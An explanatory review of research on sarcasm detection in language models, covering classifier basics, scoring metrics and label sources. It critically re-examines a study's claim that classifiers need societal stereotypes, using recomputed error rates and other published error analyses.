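# Sarcasm detection and social stereotypes in language models

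## What does a sarcasm classifier do, and what counts as a stereotype?

A sarcasm classifier is a computer model that labels a text as sarcastic or not sarcastic. In *When Do “More Contexts” Help with Sarcasm Recognition?*, Nimase and Hong (2024) argued from a few examples that such a model may need to learn society's prejudices before it can label certain remarks correctly.

The remark "What a smart professor", said just after a professor has made a dim comment, seems to fit the claim. The example comes from *Seeing bias in irony*, for which Beukeboom and Burgers (2020) ran two experiments on what people infer from ironic remarks about groups. On their account, the speaker alludes to the common expectation that professors are clever while pointing out that this one has failed to meet it. A listener unaware of this expectation would presumably miss part of the joke, but might still recognise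 it as a joke, since "smart" clashes with the dim comment whatever one believes about professors.

Detecting sarcasm matters because companies and researchers use software to tally opinions in product reviews and social media posts, a practice called opinion mining. Software that takes sarcasm literally can count a complaint as praise, as with "Oh, great, another meeting!", an example from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025). Content moderators face a related problem because a sarcastic post can insult someone in polite words or repeat a hateful opinion to mock it.

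### Irony and sarcasm

In verbal irony, the speaker's words express one evaluation but the speaker means a contrary one. Sarcasm is a form of verbal irony that is usually cutting, though datasets often use the two terms interchangeably.

"Contrary" should be read loosely. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, criticise the field's common working definition, "saying the opposite", because sarcasm also takes the form of understatement, exaggeration and rhetorical questions. In one tweet collected by Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, a user asks a company whether all its drivers take a course on how to tailgate. The question has no clear opposite, and the user explained that it was a complaint about bad driving.

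The same words can be sincere or sarcastic depending on the context. "Well done!" is praise after an excellent performance and mockery after an atrocious one. *CASCADE + BERT*, a Stanford student project by Nashold, gives the example "I think Reagan was one of the best Presidents of our lifetime", which a reader can classify only by knowing who Reagan was and what the writer thinks of him. A text classifier lacks the tone of voice and facial expressions that help listeners in conversation. Many datasets also leave out the surrounding conversation, so the classifier may receive "What a smart professor" without the dim comment that prompted it. The stereotype that professors are smart would then, on its own, favour the sincere reading if anything.

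### From text to label

A classifier first turns the text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence, learned from the texts in which it occurs. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, begins with the simplest kind, which counts neighbouring words. In its Wikipedia counts, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. The counts are 60 and 0 for "strawberry", and 5 and 1,670 for "digital". As directions on a graph, (442, 2) and (60, 0) are close together and (5, 1,670) is far from both, so a computer can calculate that "cherry" is more similar to "strawberry" than to "digital". Modern systems also learn from which words occur together, but they produce denser lists, typically 768 numbers for a sentence in the kind of model that Nimase and Hong used.

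The second step turns the embedding into a label. The simplest method is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, set out as follows. The program multiplies each number x in the list by a weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then squeezes z into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(sarcastic) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

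A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives about 0.88. The classifier outputs "sarcastic" when the probability is above 0.5. A neural network amounts to many such units stacked in layers.

The weights come from training on texts with gold labels, which are the answers a dataset treats as correct (1 for sarcastic, 0 for not sarcastic). For each text, the program computes a probability, compares it with the gold label, and shifts every weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the matching input. Suppose all the weights start at zero, so that the first guess is 0.5, and the gold label is 1. The guess is 0.5 too low, so with a step size of 0.1, an input of 3 raises its weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15. After thousands of these updates, the weights favour whatever patterns accompanied the label "sarcastic" in the training texts. Some of those patterns may reflect how sarcasm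 works, and others may reflect whom the users of a particular forum like to mock, but the training procedure does not distinguish between them.

A newer alternative is to ask a large language model for the label in plain English. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on four standard datasets. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, averaged a macro-F1 score (explained below) of 67.8% with a direct prompt. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model with further training on each dataset, averaged 70.4%. The best result, 77.7%, came from a chain of GPT-4o prompts that retrieved similar labelled examples, chose a plan of analysis, examined the text from several angles such as rhetoric or background knowledge, and then gave a verdict. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that also process sound and video. On one dataset, the best general model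 without special training reached 63.1%, compared with 70.1% for a conventional classifier. A small general model scored higher than both after training on the task. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o, so none of these figures is an upper limit.

### Scoring a classifier

Papers in this field often report four scores. Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of the texts it labels sarcastic that are sarcastic according to the gold labels. Recall is the share of the sarcastic texts that it finds. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two.

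Imagine 100 texts, 50 sarcastic and 50 not. The table compares a classifier of middling quality with one that calls everything sarcastic.

| | Middling classifier | "Everything is sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic texts labelled sarcastic | 30 | 50 |
| Sarcastic texts labelled not sarcastic | 20 | 0 |
| Other texts labelled sarcastic | 10 | 50 |
| Other texts labelled not sarcastic | 40 | 0 |
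| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Precision | 75% | 50% |
| Recall | 60% | 100% |
| F1 | 67% | 67% |

The second classifier has learned nothing, yet its F1 equals that of the first. An F1 in the high sixties on a balanced dataset is therefore no evidence of skill without separate figures for precision and recall. Macro-F1 avoids this problem by computing F1 once for the sarcastic texts and once for the others, then averaging the two. The first classifier has a macro-F1 of 70%, and the second has 33%.

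Accuracy can be misleading when sarcasm is rare. Earlier research that Jang and Frassinelli cite puts the usual share of sarcasm at 8 to 12%. If 10 out of 100 texts are sarcastic, a classifier that labels every text "not sarcastic" is 90% accurate but finds none of the sarcastic ones.

### Who decides what is sarcastic?

All these scores measure agreement with a sarcasm dataset's gold labels. Those labels record perceived sarcasm if outside annotators judged the texts, or intended sarcasm if each text's author reported what they meant, and the two often differ.

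Oprea and Magdy compared intended and perceived sarcasm. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had written, along with an explanation of the sarcastic one and a sincere rewording. Three annotators then judged part of the collection by majority vote. They recognised 61 of the 87 tweets that were meant sarcastically, and also saw sarcasm in 50 of the 372 that were not. Scored as a classifier, the annotators have a precision of 55%, a recall of 70% and an F1 of 62%. Their accuracy is 83%, but calling every tweet sincere would have scored 81%.

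Annotators also disagree with each other. Three people labelled the same 436 texts for *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset in an African language, and called 41%, 46% and 31% of them sarcastic. All three had recognised the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence before applying the label.

An easier alternative to asking authors is to collect posts they tagged themselves, with #sarcasm on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit. These self-reports are noisy. Someone who writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" is probably not being sarcastic, and many sarcastic people never use a tag. None of the tweets in Oprea and Magdy's collection had one. In an older Twitter dataset, annotators who saw tweets with the tags removed judged 58% of the originally tagged tweets not sarcastic.

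A classifier's measured performance depends partly on whose judgment of sarcasm is used as the label. Jang and Frassinelli had people type replies to imagined situations and rate their own sarcasm, then had several other people rate each reply. The three models they trained scored 3 to 5 points higher in F1 with the other people's ratings than with the writers' own. They suggest this is because a model, like an annotator, has no access to the speaker's motives. Consistent with this, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that an author's earlier posts helped predict whether the author intended sarcasm, but not whether annotators perceived it.

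The right kind of label depends on the task. Oprea and Magdy argue that opinion mining needs the author's intention, while hate-speech detection also has to consider how different audiences might take a post. For remarks about social groups, the choice also matters because an annotator's beliefs about the group may have shaped the gold label. A classifier that disagrees with that label may still be right about what the author intended.

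### Four things called "bias"

In the argument over whether classifiers need bias, "bias" has at least four meanings, and reasoning that holds for one can fail for another.

A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a social group, for example that professors are clever. It need not be hostile. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from ordinary text even if the developer doesn't intend it. Jurafsky and Martin describe an example from embeddings learned from news articles. If you take the numbers for "computer programmer", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the nearest occupation to the result is "homemaker". A classifier built on such embeddings has a trace of the stereotype in its inputs. Representing a widely held belief differs from treating it as true. Beukeboom and Burgers make the same point about human listeners, who can notice a speaker's stereotype and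 reject it.

An attitude is a positive or negative evaluation of a person, group or idea. Disliking Ronald Reagan is an attitude, and it doesn't have to rest on any belief about actors, Californians or Republicans. Beukeboom and Burgers likewise separate the valence of an impression (good or bad) from its content (such as warm or competent). Nimase and Hong use "biased" for attitudes too, including a model's supposed hostility to one contestant on a television show. Whether Nashold's Reagan sentence is sarcastic depends on the writer's attitude to Reagan, which a model has to estimate without substituting its own opinion.

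Other cases depend on ordinary knowledge of the world. Nashold trained a classifier on Reddit comments and read some of its mistakes. In one exchange, a user asked which song would make a good plot for a film, and another replied "christmas shoes". The reply is sarcastic because many people find that song cheesy, an opinion that doesn't involve any social group. Nashold counted missing knowledge of this sort among the largest sources of error. The line between this knowledge and stereotypes is not always clear, though. People's expectation that professors are clever is also a fact about the world, and a model could store it in much the same way as a song's reputation.

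Last, engineers use "bias" for a statistical skew in a model's errors. (The constant b in the formula above is also called a "bias term", but it is harmless.) One of the models that Oprea and Magdy tested found 79% of the intended sarcasm, but only 24% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic, so it was heavily skewed towards answering "sarcastic". A developer can often reduce such a skew by raising the probability threshold for "sarcastic" above 0.5, though this lowers recall somewhat. The adjustment doesn't involve beliefs about people. The skew becomes a social problem when the model makes more errors on texts by or about one group.

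## What did the study behind the claim find, and does it hold up?

*When Do "More Contexts" Help with Sarcasm Recognition?* is mainly about which kinds of extra information, or "contexts", most help a sarcasm classifier. Earlier researchers had mostly tried them one at a time, so Nimase and Hong compared four approaches and found that combining them worked best. They then read individual texts and proposed reasons why a model got them right or wrong. The claim about society's prejudices comes from this reading, which takes up one paragraph in the body and a short appendix.

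The strength of the claim varies across the paper. According to the abstract, a model "may need to adopt societal biases" to improve further. The discussion of examples has a weaker version, that embeddings "may need to encode undesirable biases", since encoding a belief need not mean treating it as true. One sentence in the introduction has no hedge: a model "needs to learn societal biases" to classify the remaining texts correctly. The conclusion returns to "may", so the hedged version is the fairer one to test.

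### Where the texts and labels came from

The study used three datasets. Two of them, IAC-V1 and IAC-V2, contain posts from the Internet Argument Corpus, which *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes as a collection of online debates on topics such as gun control, abortion and evolution. The third, Tweets, comes from a 2018 irony detection competition.

The people who labelled the forum posts had more context than the models did. For IAC-V2, described in *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue* (2017), Oraby, Harrison and colleagues showed annotators each reply with the post it answered, then asked whether any part of the reply was sarcastic. A classifier trained on the replies alone has to reproduce those judgments without the earlier post. The same is true of IAC-V1, since UC Santa Cruz's *Sarcasm Corpus V1* (2016) provides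 only the reply from each pair.

The "not sarcastic" labels in IAC-V2 are less uniform than the "sarcastic" ones. A "sarcastic" label required votes from at least six of nine annotators, or two of three in a later round with especially reliable annotators. Of the 3,260 "not sarcastic" posts, 2,360 came from an older dataset. An automatic filter had set aside the other 900 because they contained phrases typical of sincere posts. A model can label these 900 correctly by recognizing the filter's phrases, without learning anything about sarcasm.

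Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste built the Tweets dataset, described in *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), by searching Twitter for #irony, #sarcasm and #not. Three linguistics students checked the 3,000 results by hand, and the researchers deleted those hashtags and added 1,792 sincere tweets by the same users. The dataset's "ironic" label is broader than "sarcastic" because it includes 401 tweets about ironic situations, such as a session on event technology with internet problems.

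Van Hee and colleagues also removed from the test set any tweet whose irony readers could understand only with more context. That left 784 tweets, 311 of them ironic and 473 not. Removing them made sense for a competition, but it makes the test set an odd choice for studying remarks that depend on background knowledge about a person or group.

### The four approaches

The first approach, A1, uses word embeddings from a program called Word2Vec, on the idea that a text mixing positive and negative words may contain the contrast that signals sarcasm. The body of the paper describes adding the embeddings together, but the appendix describes joining them end to end for up to 50 words.

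A2 uses embeddings of whole sentences from either RoBERTa or BERTweet. BERTweet is a similar model trained on English tweets, which probably contain more sarcasm than RoBERTa's training texts. One of the forum posts shows why whole sentences might help. Its writer calls a terrorist attack the sort of thing they would use as an excuse to stay home from work. A1 missed the joke, which depends on the relation between two distant parts of the sentence.

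A3 adjusts BERTweet's embeddings by a method called contrastive learning. It uses a separate collection of sarcastic texts, each with sincere rewordings. For a sincere text i, an unrelated sincere text j and the sarcastic version k of text i, the program tries to make this quantity small:

L = −log [ e^(sim(i, j)/τ) / (e^(sim(i, j)/τ) + e^(sim(i, k)/τ)) ]

Here "sim" measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ is a constant, which Nimase and Hong set to 0.7. If i has a similarity of 0.9 to its sarcastic version and 0.2 to the other sincere text, the loss L is about 1.31. If training reverses the two similarities, L falls to 0.31. So the program pushes sincere and sarcastic wordings apart, even when they are about the same thing.

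A4 joins all the embeddings into one list of 39,936 numbers, then compresses it to 768. In all four approaches, a small two-layer neural network turns the numbers into a label. The table gives each approach's accuracy in percent, along with the best of the earlier results that Nimase and Hong list for comparison.

| Approach | IAC-V1 | IAC-V2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Word2Vec | 49.8 | 54.9 | 39.7 |
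| A2: RoBERTa | 63.3 | 74.3 | 56.6 |
| A2: BERTweet | 54.9 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| A3: BERTweet with contrastive learning | 58.3 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| A4: all embeddings | 72.1 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| Best earlier result listed | 72.4 | 83.7 | 72.7 |

A4 roughly tied with the earlier models on the forum posts and beat them by 9 points on Tweets. Contrastive learning helped a little on IAC-V1 and hardly at all elsewhere. Nimase and Hong suggest that past progress in the field may have come more from extra data than from clever model design.

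The 9-point lead depends on which models A4 is compared with. *A Dual-Channel Framework for Sarcasm Recognition by Detecting Sentiment Conflict* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports 76.7% for its own model and 79.7% for an entry in the 2018 competition, both on the same 784 tweets. A4 is still ahead of that entry, but by about 18 tweets. The forum datasets have no official division into training and test posts, and Liu and colleagues warn that the division matters a lot for the small IAC-V1. On their test set of 320 posts, the difference between 72.1% and 72.4% is one post.

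### What changed between A3 and A4

A4 had more embeddings than the other approaches, but Nimase and Hong also trained it differently. They computed most of the embeddings beforehand and fed them in as fixed numbers, but they built BERTweet into the A4 network, so training may have adjusted BERTweet to the task. They also updated A4's weights after every 16 texts instead of every 32, which doubled the number of updates over the same five passes through the data.

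The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, was different too. A1 to A3 used cross-entropy, which for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs 2.30. For A4, Nimase and Hong used a loss based on the F-beta score, a generalisation of F1 that combines precision P and recall R:

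F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score. A larger β gives more weight to recall and a smaller one to precision. The paper does not give the value of β. Whatever its value, only A4 trained directly for a balance of precision and recall. That alone could change how often a model labels a sincere text as sarcastic.

Some evidence suggests that training details mattered a great deal. A plain RoBERTa classifier from the earlier results scored 72.1%, 82.7% and 72.7% on the three datasets, while A2, which also uses RoBERTa, scored 8 to 16 points lower. On the forum posts, the earlier classifier alone did about as well as all of A4's embeddings together.

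A1's results look more like a training failure than evidence that word embeddings don't work. On IAC-V1 and Tweets, its recall is 100% and its precision equals its accuracy, so it called every text sarcastic. On IAC-V2 it called nearly every text sarcastic. Oraby and colleagues had fed Word2Vec embeddings of the IAC-V2 posts to a simple classifier and got an F1 of 74% for the sarcastic posts and 72% for the others, so the embeddings contain useful information. A1 may have had too little training. If IAC-V1 had 1,596 training posts, as in Liu and colleagues' version, five passes in batches of 32 would give 250 updates, and the step size was tiny (0.00001).

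A2 and A3 were not strong on Tweets either. Calling every tweet sincere would be right 60.3% of the time, which is better than A2 with RoBERTa. A simple classifier from Van Hee and colleagues, which looks only at which words a tweet contains, was 63.5% accurate, better than A3 and about the same as BERTweet. So a tweet that A1, A2 and A3 all misjudged but A4 got right was not necessarily hard.

### The six examples

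Nimase and Hong discuss six texts in connection with bias. A4 got two of them wrong, and they argue that it might have needed a bias to get those right. It got the other four right after A1 to A3 had failed, and they argue that it may have acquired a bias to do so.

| Subject of the text | A1 to A3 | A4 | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-lifers and Nazis | not reported | sarcastic | not sarcastic |
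| VPC and FBI | not reported | not sarcastic | sarcastic |
| Katie of *The Apprentice* | sarcastic | not sarcastic | not sarcastic |
| Obama and Hillary | sarcastic | not sarcastic | not sarcastic |
| Chris Brown | sarcastic | not sarcastic | not sarcastic |
| Intelligent design | not sarcastic | sarcastic | sarcastic |

**Pro-lifers and Nazis.** The writer of this forum post claims that the tactics of pro-lifers (opponents of abortion) "make the Nazis look like the little league". The writer then blames terrorism on women's right to abortion, adds "Wow", and demands to know how the two relate. Nimase and Hong write that "to understand the sarcasm" a model may need negativity towards pro-lifers, to align them with Nazis. But the gold label is "not sarcastic", and A4 wrongly classified the post as sarcastic.

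The study's explanation is partly defensible. If a model already associates pro-lifers with bad things, comparing them to Nazis creates no contrast, and the model may correctly classify the insult as sincere. But the writer's hostility is plain from the sentence itself, so a model could detect it without associating pro-lifers with anything good or bad.

A4 may instead have reacted to the wording. Oraby and colleagues had annotators judge 153 forum posts containing "wow", and they labelled 44% sarcastic, compared with an estimated 12% of posts in general. "I mean, seriously" and the wild exaggeration may also have led A4 to label the post sarcastic. The gold label is debatable too, because the sentence about terrorism seems to repeat an opponent's argument to ridicule it, which many people would call sarcasm. The post's generalisation that pro-lifers use extreme tactics is arguably a stereotype,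 but it is much less clear that a model needs it to choose the label.

In the second failure, someone complains that the VPC has a political agenda, asks "The FBI?", and compares an opponent's reasoning to believing that Coke tastes better than Pepsi because a Coke commercial says so. Nimase and Hong suggest that a model may need to be biased against conspiracy theorists to recognise the sarcasm, but there are no conspiracy theorists in the text. The exchange comes from a forum where people argue about gun control, so VPC almost certainly stands for the Violence Policy Center, an American nonprofit that campaigns for gun control and publishes reports based partly on FBI data.

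Read this way, the remark is about trusting an interested party. A model lacks the ordinary knowledge that the VPC is an advocacy group and that advertisements are not impartial. It also lacks the post that the writer was answering, which might explain the abrupt question about the FBI. The writer has a negative attitude to the VPC, but states it in the first sentence. The remark involves no group stereotype, unless the belief that campaigners slant the facts counts as one. A4's answer isn't absurd, since a mocking analogy can also be a literal argument.

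One tweet reads "Katie pisses me off so bad", followed by the name of the television show *The Apprentice*. Nimase and Hong suggest that A4 may have become biased against Katie, a contestant. But the writer states the annoyance outright, and nothing in the tweet hints at a different meaning, so even a reader who has never heard of Katie can understand it.

A4 may also have learned a negative association with Katie. The training set has only 3,834 tweets on all sorts of subjects, so it is unlikely to contain many about one contestant, though BERTweet's earlier training may have included more. But "pisses me off" already explains anything that such an association would explain.

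**Obama and Hillary.** This tweet accuses Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton of persuading Ukraine to disarm in return for protection, and adds that they "need to keep at least one promise". The suggested bias is against the two politicians. The barbed last sentence implies a string of broken promises, and a model might reasonably be uncertain about it. But the complaint as a whole is literal, and a model can recognise this from the writer's anger, whatever the facts about Ukraine. The attitude concerns two individuals, and the tweet does not depend on a belief about Democrats, women or any other group.

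The writer of the tweet about Chris Brown says that every time they try to like the singer, he does something to "royally eff that up", and calls him "a chronic loose cannon". Nimase and Hong suggest a bias against Brown. However, positive words such as "like" and "royally" often accompany sarcasm when a complaint follows, so a model that only counts positive and negative words could mistake the tweet for sarcasm. A model that processes the whole sentence can use the context that the writer tried to like Brown and failed. This would explain A4's success, and it is the advantage Nimase and Hong claim for sentence embeddings.

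**Intelligent design.** The last example is the most favourable to Nimase and Hong. A forum user, writing "as an ignorant layman", claims not to understand how anyone could deny that the genetic code is a product of intelligent design (the idea that a designer made living things). A4 correctly called this sarcastic. Nimase and Hong suggest that A4 may have become biased against intelligent design and learned to mock it.

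"Ignorant layman" may be mock modesty, and "how anyone could possibly" is the sort of exaggeration that often signals sarcasm. But a sincere believer in intelligent design could have written the same sentence. To do more than guess, a reader needs to know something about the writer or the conversation. The post begins with "Again", which suggests that the writer had said something similar before. The annotators may have had some of this context, since they saw the post it answered, but the model had none.

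A model could still get the label right by learning that praise of intelligent design on this forum is usually a joke. It would then be associating a viewpoint with mockery, possibly because of a stereotype that creationists are ignorant. It could certainly have learned something like this from the forum's posts. One of the sarcastic posts that Oraby and colleagues print as examples sneers at "typical" creationist questions. A model that relied on this shortcut would mistake sincere believers' posts for jokes.

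However, either this post is unusual or the paper contains a reporting error. Nimase and Hong report that A1 called the post "not sarcastic", but A1 called every IAC-V1 text sarcastic, so the post must come from IAC-V2. A1 missed only 1.9% of the sarcastic posts in that dataset, or about ten posts if the test set was the same size as Liu and colleagues' (1,042 posts, about half of them sarcastic).

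### A simpler explanation for the three tweets

The tweets about Katie, Obama and Hillary, and Chris Brown are all sincere, and A4 avoided a false alarm on each. The paper's precision and recall let readers calculate how many false alarms each model raised on the whole test set.

A2 with RoBERTa has a recall of 81.7%, so it found 0.817 × 311 = 254 of the sarcastic tweets. Its precision is 47.3%, meaning that 47.3% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic, so it flagged 254 / 0.473 = 537 in total. The other 283 were sincere. The test set has 473 sincere tweets, so the false-alarm rate is 283 / 473 = 60%. It labelled the remaining 190 sincere tweets correctly, which gives an accuracy of (254 + 190) / 784 = 56.6%, matching the figure in the paper.

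The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Model | Sarcastic tweets found (of 311) | Sincere tweets flagged (of 473) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Word2Vec | 311 | 473 | 100% |
| A2: RoBERTa | 254 | 283 | 60% |
| A2: BERTweet | 252 | 225 | 48% |
| A3: BERTweet with contrastive learning | 253 | 234 | 49% |
| A4: all embeddings | 285 | 115 | 24% |

A1 flagged every tweet, so its labels for the three tweets are uninformative. RoBERTa, BERTweet and A3 each flagged around half of all sincere tweets or more, presumably including many on everyday topics. A4 flagged 119 fewer sincere tweets than A3, so it corrected at least 119 of A3's false alarms. Three of the tweets it corrected express dislike of a famous person, which is common on Twitter. Nimase and Hong do not report how they chose their examples or how many corrected tweets mention no person.

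A4 also found over 30 more sarcastic tweets than A3, so it did not simply become more reluctant to answer "sarcastic". It seems to have become better in general at telling sarcastic tweets from non-sarcastic ones. It may also have become better calibrated. About half of the training tweets are sarcastic, and A4 flagged 51% of the test tweets as sarcastic, while RoBERTa flagged 69%.

Other models have achieved low false-alarm rates with quite different methods. Liu and colleagues report that the competition entry with 79.7% accuracy used word embeddings and many hand-written rules for cleaning up tweets. Its precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of 12%, though it missed a third of the sarcastic tweets. This doesn't prove that either model was free of learned negative associations with particular celebrities. But a large improvement across the whole test set is enough to explain three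 corrected tweets, so the claim that a model learned a separate negative association for each celebrity needs its own evidence.

The calculation is less helpful for the intelligent design post, where A4 corrected a miss instead of a false alarm. On IAC-V2, the A2 and A3 models missed between 22% and 25% of the sarcastic posts, and A4 missed 19%. This is a modest improvement, about 30 fewer misses than A3 on a test set the size of Liu and colleagues'. A4 may have got the intelligent design post right by reading the wording better or by relying on an association with creationism, and the overall scores don't show which.

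### How the bias explanation could be tested

Nimase and Hong examined A4's inputs and outputs but did not test how the model got from one to the other. They could, for example, have run an ablation, which involves removing one component and retraining the model. This would show whether the correction of the Katie tweet depended on BERTweet, the new loss or something else. They could also have used probing, which involves training a second, simple classifier on the embeddings to see whether they contain specific information, such as a negative evaluation of Chris Brown. Even a positive probing result would not show whether A4 used that information.

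Swapping identities would test this more directly. One could replace "Katie" with "Tom" or an invented name and check whether A4 still calls the tweet sincere. If it does, a dislike of Katie did not affect the answer. For the forum post, one could replace "intelligent design" with "natural selection" and change nothing else. If A4's answer went from "sarcastic" to "not sarcastic", it would be relying on the topic, but that alone would not show whether it had learned a prejudice or a fair estimate of who jokes about what on this forum.

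Nimase and Hong call their reading of individual texts "a starting point". This method has an advantage over accuracy figures, which don't show why a model succeeds. Most of their examples don't support their worry, but it could still be right, because a model can learn from its training posts whom a forum's users like to mock.

The researchers' proposals for further work are sensible whether or not bias contributes to accuracy. They call for research into whether larger language models reduce the problem, and say the answer is uncertain. They also propose working with social media companies to limit harmful training data, and with social institutions to keep biased models out of use.

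The proposal most relevant to their claim is to measure these biases systematically and develop a way to identify the training texts that matter most for recognising a particular sarcastic remark. Such a method could show whether A4's answer on the intelligent design post came from jokes about creationists or from posts on other subjects with similar mock modesty. If A4 missed the post after retraining without the creationist jokes, but still caught it after retraining without an equal number of other sarcastic posts, that would be direct evidence that it had used what it learned about creationists from the forum.

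## What do other studies say the hard cases lack?

In five error analyses published between 2022 and 2025, researchers read misclassified texts and mostly attributed the errors to missing context, missing general knowledge and wrong labels. None of the analyses lists stereotypes as a cause. If models often failed because they had not learned society's prejudices, these researchers should have noticed. A few of their examples involve a belief about a social group, but the researchers explained them in other ways.

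### What people and models get wrong

*Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), the most systematic of the five studies, compares a model with people on 1,400 English texts from the iSarcasmEval competition, 200 of them sarcastic. The writers labelled their own texts, so the gold labels record intended sarcasm. Five native speakers judged each text, and the researchers compared their majority vote with the competition's best entry, a combination of three RoBERTa-type models. The majority vote had an F1 of 61.3% for sarcasm, the model had 60.5%, and individual annotators averaged 52.3%.

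The similar scores hide different mistakes. The paper's counts add up as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 1,108 | 89 |
| People wrong | 125 | 78 |

The model made 167 errors, and people made the same error on 78 of those texts. Native speakers presumably know the common stereotypes of their own society, so the texts they misjudge are probably hard for some other reason. If so, missing stereotypes could explain at most the 89 errors that people avoided, and some of those involve typos or idioms. This limit is rough, because the five annotators could all be unaware of a stereotype from another country or a small online community.

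Abu Farha and colleagues then sorted the sarcastic texts by theme and counted the misses in each.

| Theme | Texts | Missed by people | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires context about the speaker | 50 | 14 (28%) | 29 (58%) |
| Words clash with an emoji or other emotional marker | 45 | 5 (11%) | 8 (18%) |
| Words clash with the implied feeling | 42 | 1 (2%) | 6 (14%) |
| Requires world knowledge | 31 | 13 (42%) | 15 (48%) |
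| Phrase means more than its separate words | 14 | 3 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Idiom | 9 | 2 (22%) | 4 (44%) |
| Praise of the government | 6 | 0 (0%) | 1 (17%) |
| Misspelling | 4 | 1 (25%) | 2 (50%) |

A lack of speaker context or world knowledge accounts for 27 of the human annotators' 39 misses and 44 of the model's 72. The gap is widest for speaker context, which is odd because the annotators knew no more about the speakers than the model did. They may have guessed what a typical speaker would think, and those guesses could draw on stereotypes. But they also called more texts sarcastic overall (325, compared with the model's 223), which reduces misses and increases false alarms.

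The themes cover only missed sarcasm, but most errors were false alarms (164 of 203 for people and 95 of 167 for the model). The researchers discuss some false alarms but do not count their causes.

The other four analyses are smaller or less direct. For *Error Analysis of NLP Models and Non-Native Speakers of English Identifying Sarcasm*, Cakebread-Andrews, Ha and colleagues (2024) gave 300 Reddit comments to three models and divided the same comments among 39 volunteers, three quarters of them Japanese. The researchers searched the misjudged comments for unusually frequent words, then read those words in context. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) discusses seven short texts given to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

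*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) examines a Llama 2 model's mistakes on political Reddit comments using SHAP, a method that estimates how strongly each word pushed the model towards its answer. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) lists six posts that its prompting system got wrong, each with a new human judgment.

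| Analysis | Texts examined | Who interpreted them | Causes named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Farha and colleagues | 200 sarcastic English texts and 200 Arabic ones | The researchers | Speaker context, world knowledge, idioms and others listed above |
| Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues | Errors among 300 comments | The researchers, guided by word counts | Political topics, questions, spelling, wrong labels |
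| Zhang and colleagues | 7 | The researchers | Missed context, literal reading, reliance on stock phrases |
| Gole and Miranskyy | Number not reported | One person | General confusion, missing context, wrong labels |
| Yi and colleagues | 6 | The researchers, with human judgments of each post | Complex context, poor calibration, too little varied training |

Zhang and colleagues call one of the causes they list "bias", but they mean a learned statistical association. All three models labelled "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" sarcastic, although the gold label is "not sarcastic". The researchers suspect that the models had learned to treat "I just love" as a sign of sarcasm.

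### Stereotypes under other names

A researcher who is not looking for stereotypes may classify them as "world knowledge" or miss them. In Abu Farha and colleagues' study, people recognised sarcasm that the model missed in the text "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart". The researchers plausibly suggest that the idiom "melts my heart" caused the error, but the joke also relies on the stereotype that politicians are liars. If the sentence were about nurses, many readers would take it as sincere.

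This is a better example for Nimase and Hong's claim than most of their own. It supports the weaker version of the claim, because a reader needs to know that politicians have this reputation but doesn't need to agree with it.

Another writer in the study praises a "lovely husband" for giving a steam cleaner as a birthday present. Abu Farha and colleagues list this among the texts that require more information about the author. Readers who know the cliché of the husband who buys his wife cleaning equipment have an extra clue to the sarcasm, but it may be enough to know that few people want a household appliance for their birthday.

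In other cases, an association with a group or viewpoint seems to have caused the error. Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues found that "feminist" was unusually frequent in the sincere comments that people and models mistook for sarcasm. They ranked words by a measure called keyness:

k = 2 [Oₜ ln(Oₜ/Eₜ) + Oᵣ ln(Oᵣ/Eᵣ)]

Oₜ is the number of times the word occurs in the misjudged comments, and Oᵣ is the number of times it occurs in the comparison texts. Eₜ and Eᵣ are the counts expected if the word were equally common in both. If a word occurs 8 times in the misjudged comments and 2 times in the comparison texts, and the expected count is 5 for each, k is about 3.9. "Feminist" scored 20.7 for the volunteers and 12.8 for the models.

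The researchers conclude that political topics lead to false alarms, and they suggest making certain political words count slightly less towards "sarcastic". The evidence is weak, because keyness counts occurrences, so one comment that repeats "feminist" several times can push the word up the list. Still, it points the opposite way from Nimase and Hong's worry. A model that has learned that people often mock feminists will sometimes label a sincere remark as sarcastic.

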